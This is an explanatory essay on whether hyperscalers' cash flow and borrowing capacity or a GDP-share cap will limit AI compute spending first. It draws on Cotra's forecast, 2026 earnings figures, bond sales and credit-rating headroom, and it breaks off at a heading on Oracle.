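# Whether company finances or the size of the economy will limit AI spending first

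## What are the two limits, and where did the GDP cap come from?

Training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models requires many specialised chips, along with buildings and electricity. Companies have been increasing their spending on this computing far faster than the economy grows. That cannot continue indefinitely, so anyone who forecasts AI progress some years ahead has to assume a point at which this faster growth stops. Some forecasters assume a GDP cap, which sets that point at a fixed share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all final goods and services a country produces in a year. Others argue that companies will run short of cash, credit or shareholders' patience well before their spending reaches the economy's limit.

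The two views are compatible because both limits may exist. A forecast depends on which limit spending reaches first, and tracing the money through a single company helps show how it could be either one.

### Cash in one company

Alder, a hypothetical company, rents out computing. In one year its customers pay it $100 billion, and it spends $60 billion on wages, electricity, taxes and other running costs. The remaining $40 billion is its operating cash flow, the cash the business brings in before any investment. Alder then spends $30 billion on servers, buildings and power equipment. Spending on assets that last for years is called capital expenditure, or capex. Operating cash flow minus capex leaves $10 billion of free cash flow, which Alder can save, use to repay debt or hand to its shareholders.

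The next year Alder wants to spend $55 billion on capex, but its operating cash flow stays at $40 billion, so its free cash flow is minus $15 billion. Alder may still report a large profit, because accountants spread the cost of a server over the years it is used. Alder can cover the shortfall from savings while they last. After that it needs external finance, which means borrowing, issuing new shares or leasing equipment that someone else has paid for. Some of the companies building AI data centres are already in this position.

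Suppose lenders and shareholders will give Alder at most $20 billion a year. With its savings gone, the company can then spend up to $60 billion on capex. Suppose also that Alder is the only buyer of AI computing in a country with a GDP of $10 trillion, and that a forecaster has capped such spending at 1% of GDP, or $100 billion. The cap makes no difference this year because Alder can't spend more than $60 billion. Its finances are the binding limit, meaning the one that holds spending down while other limits still leave room.

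If strong sales raised Alder's operating cash flow to $90 billion and persuaded investors to offer another $60 billion, Alder could pay for $150 billion of capex. The GDP cap would then be the binding limit, if the forecaster is right about the 1%, even though the economy had not shrunk. A company's limit can rise sharply in a year with its revenue, or fall sharply if lenders lose confidence, whereas GDP usually changes by a few per cent.

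Alder's limit is visible in its accounts and in the terms banks offer it. No one owns GDP or can spend from it, so a cap set at some percentage of GDP is a judgement about how much of a country's output people would ever devote to one purpose.

### Why forecasts need a figure for spending

People in the field use "compute" for the amount of calculation that chips carry out, counted in arithmetic operations. The compute that a buyer gets is the money spent multiplied by the computing that each dollar buys. Yearly growth factors therefore multiply too:

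growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in computing per dollar

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) used 1.3 for the second factor, the yearly improvement in compute per dollar. If spending grows by 70% a year, the compute bought each year is multiplied by 1.7 × 1.3, or about 2.2. It doubles every ten or eleven months and reaches about 53 times its starting level after five years. If spending stays flat, compute grows only through the 1.3 improvement, so it doubles about every two years and eight months and reaches 3.7 times its starting level after five years. Reaching 53 times on a flat budget would take about fifteen years.

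On the faster path, a buyer who starts at $100 billion a year and increases spending by 70% annually would be spending $1.4 trillion a year after five years. That would be nearly 5% of United States GDP, which Berg and Ho's dollar figures imply is roughly $30.5 trillion. Spending would have passed 1% of GDP shortly after the second year. Once spending reaches a GDP cap, it can grow only as fast as the economy. If the economy grows 3% a year, compute growth drops from 2.2 times a year to about 1.34 times.

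At this pace, even widely different estimates of the cap change the end of fast growth by only a few years. Raising the cap from 1% of GDP to 5% allows about three more years of fast growth, though it leaves the buyer with roughly five times as much compute. If company finances limited spending to a third of a per cent of GDP, fast growth would end about two years earlier than under the 1% cap.

### The 1% cap

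The best-known version of the GDP cap comes from the "biological anchors" forecast, which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated in September 2020. Cotra wanted to estimate when somebody could afford the compute to train a transformative AI, roughly one that would change the world economy. This required a figure for willingness to spend, meaning the most that anyone would pay. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) warned that the specific numbers were "very much in flux" and did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

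The assumption was that spending on the computation for a single training run, the long calculation that produces one model, could reach at most about 1% of the GDP of the largest country. It was based on two American government projects. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes Cotra's estimates that the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and that the Apollo programme of Moon landings cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. Those totals average 0.34% a year for Manhattan and 0.9% for Apollo. Berg and Ho give the peak-year shares as 0.4% and 0.8%, or $122 billion and $244 billion in an economy of today's size, where the 1% cap would be about $305 billion.

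1% is a rather generous reading of the precedents. Manhattan and Apollo were whole projects, including salaries, sites and failed attempts, while the cap applies only to the compute for one run. Cotra guessed that a whole AI project might cost two to ten times as much as its final run, so a run at the cap would imply a project costing between 2% and 10% of a year's GDP. The low end is a little above Manhattan's total, and the high end is nearly three times Apollo's.

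A more basic problem is that governments paid for both projects with public money, one during a war and the other during a contest with the Soviet Union, and neither project had to earn a return. The precedents therefore show how much a state has been able to divert from other uses, which is little guide to how much a lender would advance to a company.

The GDP cap in Cotra's forecast governs only the long run. For the years up to 2040, Cotra started from company balance sheets. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. Such companies had market values of around ten times their cash, close to $1 trillion, and Cotra thought one of them might borrow between 10% and 50% of its market value for such a project, adding $100 billion to $500 billion. A company could therefore put hundreds of billions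 into a project by 2040. After allowing for the project's other expenses, Cotra estimated $100 billion for the final training run. Reaching that from an assumed $1 billion in 2025 meant that spending would double about every two years. Growth would then slow until spending met the cap, after which spending would grow with the economy at 3% a year.

An economy of $30.5 trillion in 2025 that grows 3% a year reaches about $47.5 trillion in 2040, when a cap of 1% of GDP would be $475 billion. In the forecast that made the GDP cap well known, the figure drawn from company finances is roughly a fifth of that 2040 cap. To that extent, the forecast already includes the view that company finances will limit spending first, at least for the period that most people now care about.

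The forecast from Cotra's model depends heavily on its assumption about spending. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 169 participants, 80 of them "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. Hadshar and the institute replaced Cotra's inputs for hardware prices, spending and algorithms with the superforecasters' answers. Cotra had spending on the largest run doubling every 2.5 years from 2025 onwards, while the superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050 implied a doubling time of 8.4 years. With all the superforecasters' inputs, the model's median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090, and the slower growth in spending was the largest single cause of the difference.

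The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but a run had already cost more than that by 2023. Many of them had applied a modest multiplier to current costs. Cotra had instead worked backwards from what companies and countries could afford, a method that depends on getting that limit right.

### The 2020 exchange

Objections to the GDP cap came as soon as the draft was public. One online commenter found it odd to tie spending to the largest country's economy, since the money might well come from multinational companies that do not regard themselves as American or British and whose fortunes depend more on the world economy than on any national one. The commenter estimated that this would add two or three doublings at most, which still means four to six more years of growth at a two-year doubling time. Even if the world split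 into blocs, with Alphabet dominant everywhere except China and Baidu dominant there, the ceiling would be about four times higher.

The same commenter was unsure how a future company's ability to fund a huge project would compare with a past government's. A company has no army or welfare system to pay for, so it could devote a much larger fraction of its resources to AI, but those resources are much smaller than a country's. The commenter thought the two effects might cancel, leaving something like 1% of total GDP after all.

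Cotra replied that she had considered using a share of world output. Each time she tried it, she wanted to lower the percentage, because she expected coordination across the world to remain weaker than coordination within something the size of a nation. She chose GDP because it offered more reference points. Those made the number easier to estimate, but they don't show whether GDP is what would stop a company from spending.

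Cotra also sketched another method, which would derive willingness to spend from a firm's expected profit. A forecaster would estimate the surplus that a transformative model would create worldwide, the share the firm could keep, and the size of the leading firm over time, then use these to calculate what a rational firm should invest. She left this as a suggestion, and it is one of several alternatives to the cap.

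The commenter liked the idea but doubted that funding would be rational in this sense. Microsoft, for example, had enriched an owner who chose to spend some of the money on global development. If AI drew on budgets for altruism or exploration, spending could exceed what expected returns would justify. Cotra agreed that spending might be irrational but thought companies were more likely to spend too little. Transformative AI could be unprecedentedly profitable, and companies might still spend less than the profit warranted because of "capital constraints".

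Cotra's phrase describes the other limit, which is how much a firm can fund. A firm can see a profitable investment but be unable to pay for it if it doesn't have enough cash and outsiders won't provide the rest. The expected-profit method estimates how much a firm should want to spend, so a second step is needed to estimate how much it can raise.

### One training run and a whole industry

Cotra's 1% cap applies to a single training run. Much of the later argument about AI and GDP concerns the whole industry's capex, which is far larger, so the same percentage means something quite different there.

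Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is an example of how wide the gap is. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in December that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Berg and Ho's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip can be used to estimate the rough price of a run that size. A dollar's worth of H100s can perform 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second, so completing 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at 40% of that speed would take about $1.3 billion worth of chips. But the chips can be reused after the run. If they last four years, 100 days account for about $90 million of their price, or about $110 million including the other costs of a data centre.

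In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. At that rate, close to $40 billion a year, the company could pay for more than 300 runs at the rough price above. But the money also has to cover experiments, runs that lead to no product, and the computing needed each time somebody uses a model.

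The industry as a whole is a broader category still. Epoch AI, the research group that also published the work of You and of Berg and Ho, estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the world's roughly 16 million "H100-equivalents" at the end of 2025. Google and Meta held much of the rest, and not all of that went to building frontier models. The hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) build and run the largest data centres. Their reported capex covers machines for all these purposes, including those they rent to AI developers. A server that Amazon buys and Anthropic rents is capex for Amazon and a running cost for Anthropic, so adding the two together counts it twice.

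A run costing $110 million is less than one part in 2,500 of the $305 billion that the 1% cap would allow. The largest runs cost more. Kaplan's statement covered only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that Anthropic's biggest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Nesov guessed at 1.5 × 10²⁷ for the company's next and larger model. At H100 prices that is about $1.7 billion, still well under 1% of the cap. The GDP cap in its original form is therefore far from binding. A cap based on a share of GDP might matter only if it applied to the whole industry's spending, and Manhattan and Apollo are weaker precedents for that because they were single projects.

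A limit on spending would slow the growth of compute, but it might not slow gains in capability as much. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that much of the recent gain in capability had come from better algorithms, not just more compute, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expected that progress might even speed up without much larger runs, as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

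Algorithmic progress also requires compute, because researchers have to test their ideas by running experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to research labour, human or AI, to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling both makes progress twice as fast, but doubling labour while a spending limit holds research compute fixed makes it only about 1.46 times as fast. The exponents are one modeller's choice, but in any version where experiments matter, a company that runs out of money for chips also loses some of its algorithmic progress.

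## Has capital spending already passed what the companies' operations bring in?

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together spent about $31.5 billion more on capex than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft's operations still covered its capex. Over the latest twelve months the five companies still had a combined surplus of roughly $34 billion, so the shortfall is new. Its timing roughly matches a simple extrapolation published in June.

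### Where two trends meet

In that June analysis, Epoch AI used the five companies' quarterly and annual filings with the US securities regulator to add up their operating cash flow and, separately, their "cash capex", the money they paid for property and equipment. It then fitted an exponential curve, which assumes a constant growth rate, to each total. The data covered the twelve quarters from the second quarter of 2023, around the release of GPT-4, to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow had grown by about 23% a year and cash capex by about 70%. If those trends continued, capex would equal operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, and the group's free cash flow would fall to zero.

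The date follows from the gap between the growth rates and the distance left to cover. Each year the ratio of capex to operating cash flow grows by a factor of

1.70 / 1.23 ≈ 1.38

A crossing half a year after the last data point implies that the ratio on the fitted curves was then about 0.85. Starting from 0.85, the time needed to reach 1 is

ln(1 / 0.85) / ln(1.38) ≈ 0.5 years

The remaining gap between capital spending and operating cash flow is so small that their growth rates hardly affect the date when spending overtakes cash flow. If operating cash flow had started growing by 40% a year instead of 23%, that date would have been only about four months later.

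They matter much more afterwards. At the crossing, operations pay for all of the capex. After *t* years on the same trends they pay for (1.23/1.70)^*t* of it, and the rest has to come from savings or external finance:

share of capex needing other money = 1 − (1.23/1.70)^*t*

That share is about 28% after one year, 48% after two and 62% after three. If operating cash flow grew by 40% a year, the three-year figure would be 44%.

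Epoch acknowledged that its estimate of when capital spending passes operating cash flow is rough. The date falls anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026, depending on where the cash-flow fit starts between early 2022 and the second quarter of 2023. Adjusting for seasonal patterns delays it by about a quarter, because companies such as Amazon collect much of their cash at the end of the year.

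Cash capex also leaves out new finance leases, under which a company gets equipment now and pays for it over several years. With finance leases included, Microsoft's capex was $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025, compared with $35.8 billion of operating cash flow, according to Murugaboopathy and Dogra (2026), in *Analysis-AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure*. By this broader measure, Microsoft's capex had already passed its cash flow nearly three years before the date projected from the cash trend.

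More seriously, the extrapolation does not link spending to later income. Companies build data centres to earn money from them, and if the new ones earn well, operating cash flow will grow faster than 23%. Professional analysts try to allow for this. Murugaboopathy and Dogra averaged the analysts' forecasts for the same five companies and found that annual operating cash flow would rise by about $340 billion between 2025 and 2027, while capex would rise by about $534 billion, or $1.57 for each extra dollar of operating cash flow. The gap therefore widens even in forecasts that include some return on the spending.

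### The third-quarter results

*五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese round-up of the results, gives the quarter's free cash flow for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Oracle's figures cover June to August and come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026), which took them from the company's regulatory filing. Amazon's capital spending figure comes from *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍), a report on its earnings call.

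| Company | Crossing date on the June trend | Capex, Q3 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | already past | $28.5 billion | −$5.4 billion |
| Amazon | mid-2026 | $75.9 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | Q1 2027 | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Q3 2027 | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Q3 2028 | $45.2 billion, with finance leases | +$18.6 billion |

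These figures fit what the companies published. Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of −$42.4 billion for the twelve months to September, so about four-fifths of the year's shortfall came in the last quarter. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet took in $42.3 billion from operations and spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) gives the same −$2.1 billion for Meta.

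Over twelve months, the five companies' operations still brought in $34 billion more than the companies spent on capital. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the twelve-month free cash flow of the four companies other than Oracle at $62.4 billion, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. Oracle had a shortfall of about $29 billion over its latest twelve months.

A combined total also understates the shortfall, because Microsoft's surplus can't pay for Amazon's servers. The five companies' combined shortfall of $31.5 billion is about 13% of their capex, a level the formula would put roughly five months after the crossing. Without Microsoft, the other four were short by $50 billion on capex of $191 billion, or 26%, which is close to what the formula gives a full year after the crossing.

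Part of Amazon's third-quarter shortfall is seasonal. The quarter doesn't include the cash Amazon collects over the holidays, and this year Amazon also moved Prime Day, its large sales event, into the second quarter in most big countries. Over twelve months the shortfall was 20% of capex, which is still a large share for a company whose free cash flow was positive a year earlier.

### How much was one-off?

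Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft are about where the June trend put them, but free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative sooner than the trend projected. Alphabet's did so three quarters early, in the second quarter of 2026, when it was −$5.9 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Meta's did so a full year early.

Alphabet blamed part of its third-quarter free cash flow figure on two other payments. One was a European Union fine, which 王 put at $5.2 billion. The other was $3.2 billion spent building up inventory, which the company linked to sales of complete systems based on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Without these payments, free cash flow would have been about −$0.6 billion, close to break-even.

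The fine is clearly a one-off, but the inventory spending is harder to classify, because a growing hardware business will keep needing stock. Rijo found that Alphabet put $11 billion of cash into inventory in the first nine months of 2026. Adding back only the fine leaves −$3.9 billion. The second quarter was also negative, even though Alphabet had not yet paid the fine.

Alphabet will find it harder to cover its capital spending from operations in the fourth quarter, when it has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion to meet its plan for the year. Rijo's figures imply that operations brought in about $52 billion in the last quarter of 2025. If that grows by 13%, as operating cash flow did over the first nine months, it will reach $59 billion, below the planned range. If it grows by about 28%, the rate with the fine and the inventory added back, it will reach $67 billion, near the middle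 of the range. So even without the unusual items, Alphabet would probably have been near break-even this year, earlier than the trend implied.

Meta's free cash flow was −$2.1 billion, but how much of that came from a legal settlement depends on when Meta pays it. Xinhua reported a $9.9 billion charge for a settlement with US states over teenagers' mental health. A charge lowers profit when the company records it, but lowers cash flow only when the company pays. If Meta paid the full $9.9 billion during the quarter, its free cash flow would otherwise have been about +$7.8 billion, and its capital spending passed its operating cash flow this early only because of the settlement. If it paid nothing, the settlement explains none of the shortfall and will reduce cash flow later. The whole settlement is $18 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit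 profit amid AI race* (2026).

There is weak evidence that most of the charge was unpaid. Without the charge, Meta's operating income was about $2.3 billion higher than a year earlier, and its operating cash flow rose by a similar amount, nearly $3 billion. A large payment to the states should have left cash flow much lower.

Meta's ability to cover its capital spending from operations will probably worsen in the fourth quarter. Its guidance implies capital spending of $49 billion to $59 billion that quarter, while its operating cash flow in the third quarter was $32.8 billion. Meta expects revenue to rise by up to $11.4 billion between the two quarters. Even if all of that increase became cash, operations would bring in about $44 billion, which is about $5 billion less than the low end of the implied spending.

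财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) noted that late deliveries of capacity from suppliers held down Microsoft's capex, which was about $5.5 billion below the $50.7 billion analysts had expected. If Microsoft had spent that extra $5.5 billion in the quarter, its surplus would still have been about $13 billion. But Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release also shows that it returned $10.2 billion to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, which would have left about $3 billion.

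### Plans for the rest of 2026 and for 2027

Fitzgerald tracks what four of the companies have told investors they will spend in 2026. The January figure for Microsoft is an estimate. Most of the increase in planned spending since January had come by July. In October, Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion and Microsoft cut its figure by the same amount.

| Company | Guidance in October | Guidance in January |
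| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $220 billion | $200 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | $175–185 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $115–135 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | over $140 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion | over $640 billion |

Not all of this spending is on AI. Amazon's $220 billion includes robots and satellites, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026), though most of it is for AI data centres. The $220 billion would be 72% more than the $128 billion Amazon spent in 2025, an increase almost exactly in line with the trend rate. In the third quarter, the four companies' capex, including finance leases, was 84% higher than a year earlier.

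Oracle plans $90 billion to $95 billion of capital spending for its fiscal year ending in May 2027. It expects to pay no more than $70 billion of that in net cash, according to 龙 in *甲骨文电话会*. Some customers now pay in advance or supply their own hardware, which moves part of the financing from Oracle to them. Prepayments may also have raised Oracle's operating cash flow in its latest quarter. Its capex and free cash flow imply that operations brought in about $23 billion in those three months, compared with $32 billion in the whole previous fiscal year.

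The companies have mostly described their 2027 spending plans without giving figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly", while Meta has put off giving a figure. Gerut reported that Alphabet alone is expected to spend $300 billion, 50% more than in 2026. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies in the table will probably spend a combined $1 trillion.

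Capex of $1 trillion in 2027 would be 37% above a base of $730 billion, only about half the June trend's growth rate of 70%. If capex grew by 37% a year and operating cash flow by 23%, 10% of capex would need other funding one year after capex passed operating cash flow, compared with 28% at the June trend. But early estimates have been unreliable. Murugaboopathy and Dogra noted that analysts' average estimate of the five hyperscalers' 2026 capex rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. A revision half that size to the 2027 estimate would bring growth most of the way back to 70%.

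S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), published in August, forecasts negative free operating cash flow at all five hyperscalers and at SpaceX in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. The forecast is most doubtful for Microsoft, which still had a surplus in the autumn and would keep it until 2028 if the June trend continued.

The recovery in 2029 depends on S&P Global Ratings' assumption, which it generally applies in its models, that revenue will accelerate and capex will grow more slowly from 2028. If the June trend continues, neither happens and the gap keeps widening. The two forecasts agree closely about the next year but differ on whether the companies can, or will choose to, bring spending back towards what they earn.

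### Large profits with no cash left over

The five companies reported combined net income of about $98 billion in the quarter when they fell $31.5 billion short. Amazon had the highest operating margin in its history. Companies can report high profits despite a cash shortfall because they pay for a server at once but deduct its cost from profit gradually, as depreciation.

Alphabet's capex in the third quarter was $51.4 billion, about six times its depreciation of $8.4 billion. About 65% of its technical infrastructure spending went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally depreciates over six years, and the rest on data centres, which it depreciates over seven to 40 years. If the same split applies to all of the quarter's capex and the data centres are depreciated over 20 years, the spending will reduce profit by about $1.6 billion, or 3% of that capex, in each later quarter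 once the assets are in use.

Depreciation builds up because each quarter's capex adds new charges to those from earlier quarters. Alphabet's depreciation was 49% higher than a year earlier, while its capex had more than doubled. If capex levelled off, depreciation would keep rising for years until it caught up. It will catch up sooner at Microsoft, since 财联社 reported that about 75% of the company's capex now goes on short-lived assets such as processors, compared with half of it a year ago. Current profits are therefore a poor guide to whether the spending will pay for itself.

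A company can have negative free cash flow without being close to insolvency, or unable to pay its debts. Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion in a year, and it had a shortfall only because it chose to invest $210.7 billion. Meta had more than $82 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover its third-quarter gap almost forty times over (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). But the companies can no longer pay for their expansion entirely out of current income, which is the position the hypothetical Alder was in during its second year.

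Alphabet has already gone from funding itself to raising outside money. Rijo reported that in the third quarter it sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, more than four times the amount by which its capital spending exceeded its operating cash flow, and bought back no stock. It could return to funding itself by cutting capital spending, but not quickly, because Fitzgerald quotes the company as saying it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. That is about five years of its current operating cash flow.

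## How much more can the companies borrow in their own names?

A company that spends more on capex than its operations bring in runs into a limit only if outside money costs more or is harder to get than its own. In the simplest theory of corporate finance, neither is true. Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed in *The Cost of Capital, Corporation Finance and the Theory of Investment* (1958) that in a market without taxes, bankruptcy costs or differences in what people know, a company's mix of debt and shares has no effect on its total value. Investors who dislike the mix can offset it by borrowing or lending themselves, so they won't pay more for one mix than another. In such a market, a data centre with a good enough expected return would get built whether or not the builder had the cash, and negative free cash flow would be no reason to expect less spending.

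Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf (1984) dropped the assumption that investors know as much as managers. In their example, a company's existing assets are equally likely to be worth $150 million or $50 million, and only the managers know which. The company needs $100 million for a project that would add $20 million of value in the good case and $10 million in the bad one. If it sold shares in both cases, investors would value the company, including the project, at the average of $115 million before putting in their $100 million. The old shareholders would keep 115/215 of the company, or 53%. In the good case, the company would be worth $270 million and their part $144 million. That is less than the $150 million they would have if the company did nothing, so the managers would turn down the project even though it is profitable.

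Investors can work this out too, so they take a share sale as bad news. Using internal cash avoids the problem, and issuing safe debt mostly avoids it because the debt's value hardly depends on what the managers know. Companies should therefore prefer internal cash, then debt, and sell shares last.

In *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment* (1988), Steven Fazzari, Glenn Hubbard and Bruce Petersen looked for evidence of such constraints at 422 American manufacturers from 1970 to 1984. They reasoned that companies paying almost no dividends probably needed all their cash, so their investment should follow cash flow most closely. As they expected, after controlling for investment opportunities, an extra dollar of cash flow came with 46 cents more investment at the 49 companies with the lowest dividends, and 23 cents more at those with the highest.

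Steven Kaplan and Luigi Zingales (1997) read the annual reports of those same 49 companies. In about 85% of the years they examined, they found no sign that the company lacked the funds to invest more. Investment followed cash flow most closely at the companies that seemed least constrained. This may be because strong sales bring in cash and also make expansion more attractive. Kaplan and Zingales later pointed out that the dividend test would have classed Microsoft as constrained in the 1990s, when it held billions of dollars in cash but paid no dividend on its ordinary shares. Fazzari and his co-authors replied that a company may hoard cash because it expects trouble raising more.

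The dispute is a reason not to treat the hyperscalers' cash shortfall as proof of a limit. Both sides accepted that a company is constrained when outside money costs more than its own cash by a wider margin than the project's risk justifies. The hyperscalers' borrowing terms are therefore better evidence of a limit than the shortfall.

### What a company can use before it borrows

Share buybacks are the easiest thing to give up, because the company hasn't promised them to anyone. Alphabet has already stopped its own. Dividends come next, but managers rarely cut them, because shareholders see a cut as a sign of trouble. After that, a company can run down its cash. American companies had a lot of it when the boom began. According to an S&P Global analysis quoted by CFO Dive, S&P 500 companies held cash worth 3.3 times their capex in 2021, three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom.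 The ratio has been falling since.

The companies have not used up one buffer before turning to the next, so heavy borrowing doesn't mean that the earlier buffers are gone. Microsoft sold bonds in October while its free cash flow was still positive and it was still buying back shares. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, cited the need to preserve cash flow and flexibility (Azhar, 2026, *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says*). Meta had nearly as much cash as debt when it borrowed in November. Borrowing while lenders are willing lets a company keep its cash for a year when they may not be, much as Fazzari and his co-authors argued.

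### The borrowing so far

FactSet (2026) calculated in July that the five hyperscalers' new debt rose from 9% of capex in fiscal 2024 to 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026, bringing their total debt to about $700 billion. Bonds account for much of the increase. Atkins (2026) reported in *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* that the five sold less than $17 billion of bonds in the United States in 2024, $93.3 billion in 2025 and $182.0 billion in 2026 up to 30 October. They sold no more than about $50 billion in any year from 2020 to 2024, according to Vanguard data in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*.

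The American figures leave out bond sales in other currencies. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) puts these at about $36 billion for Amazon and $35 billion for Alphabet. Adding these and Meta's November bond sales of $15 billion and €9 billion brings the five companies' total for the year to roughly $280 billion. That is about a third of the nearly $800 billion of capex that FactSet derived from the companies' guidance for 2026, though some of the borrowed money replaces old debt.

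Amazon made the largest bond sale, $37 billion on 10 March, and sold another €14.5 billion in the same week. It has since sold $25 billion more in a single deal, and Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and Microsoft have each made a sale of that size. According to Atkins, ten of the 21 largest corporate bond deals ever took place this year, though companies outside this group made some of them.

On 1 December Amazon priced another $13 billion of bonds, due in 2030, at only 0.75% interest, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale*. A month earlier, Microsoft had agreed to pay 5.20% on five-year notes. Amazon's rate is so low because buyers can convert the bonds into shares at a price 30% above the 1 December close. If the shares do well, existing shareholders bear part of the cost.

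### How ratings set the room to borrow

Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. One of their main measures is leverage, which is debt divided by EBITDA, a company's yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Net leverage subtracts cash from debt first. In July FactSet put the typical threshold for a downgrade at net leverage of 1.0 to 1.5 for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and all four were well below it. The room left before a downgrade is then

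headroom = threshold × EBITDA − net debt

Meta is a useful case because S&P, the rating agency, has recently warned about it. Its debt was $83.7 billion at the end of September, according to LSEG data in Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale to fund AI* (2026). Subtracting its cash and securities of more than $82 billion leaves net debt of under $2 billion. Its third-quarter operating cash flow was equivalent to $131 billion a year. Companies pay interest and tax out of EBITDA before arriving at operating cash flow, so the second is usually a cautious stand-in for the first. On that basis Meta's headroom is

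at a threshold of 1.0: 1.0 × $131 billion − $2 billion = $129 billion

at a threshold of 1.5: 1.5 × $131 billion − $2 billion = $195 billion

The November bond sales don't change this, because they added about as much to Meta's cash as to its debt.

If Meta's quarterly shortfall stayed at the third quarter's $2.1 billion, even the smaller figure would last 15 years. But Meta plans to spend far more, and S&P expects its yearly cash deficit to peak at $71 billion in 2027, according to *Meta faces S&P downgrade as 2027 AI capex forecast tops $225bn* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, $5.9 billion a month, Meta would use up the headroom in 22 to 33 months. Paying the whole $18 billion legal settlement would shorten that by about three months.

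S&P expects Meta to reach the threshold sooner. At the end of October it changed the outlook on Meta's AA- rating from stable to negative, meaning it could downgrade Meta within two years. IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026) reported that S&P expected leverage to rise from about 0.1 last year to above 1.0 in 2027. Rijo reports that the agency's forecast for 2028 is 1.3. S&P's forecast is higher partly because it counts Meta's leased data centres, which the calculation above leaves out. Moody's, another rating agency, is more optimistic and expects Meta to keep holding more cash than debt. It rated the November bonds Aa3, its equivalent of AA-.

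Lenders would keep lending to Meta past the threshold, because a one-step downgrade would still leave it at A+, far above the lowest investment grade. Meta could also afford the interest. If it borrowed the whole $129 billion at 6.25%, the rate on its new seven-year notes, it would pay about $8 billion a year, or 6% of its operating cash flow. The headroom is the amount Meta can borrow before its credit weakens enough to make borrowing more expensive.

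Over several years, earnings growth matters more than starting headroom. A company with leverage of 1.0 can add a dollar of net debt for each dollar of growth in its yearly EBITDA without raising that leverage. Brill, a bond manager at Invesco, calculated that hyperscaler debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024 and yearly EBITDA by $323 billion, or about $1.13 of new debt per dollar of new EBITDA. He expects the group's free cash flow to fall to about −$200 billion in 2027. If EBITDA keeps rising by some $180 billion a year, close to its recent pace, borrowing to cover that shortfall would add about $1.11 of debt per dollar of new EBITDA, near the bottom of the range of thresholds. Brill expects EBITDA to grow faster than that, by 30% a year from 2026 to 2029. If earnings stopped growing, every dollar of the shortfall would use up headroom.

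EBITDA leaves out depreciation, so it also overstates how easily a company can repay debt if its main assets wear out quickly. FactSet estimated that processors and servers make up about 60% of hyperscaler capex in 2026, compared with 43% in 2022. A company has to replace this equipment every few years to maintain its revenue, so it can't use all of its EBITDA to repay debt. The last of Meta's new euro notes fall due in 2065, probably thirty years after the company scraps any servers it buys with the money.

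### Oracle, where the limit already matters

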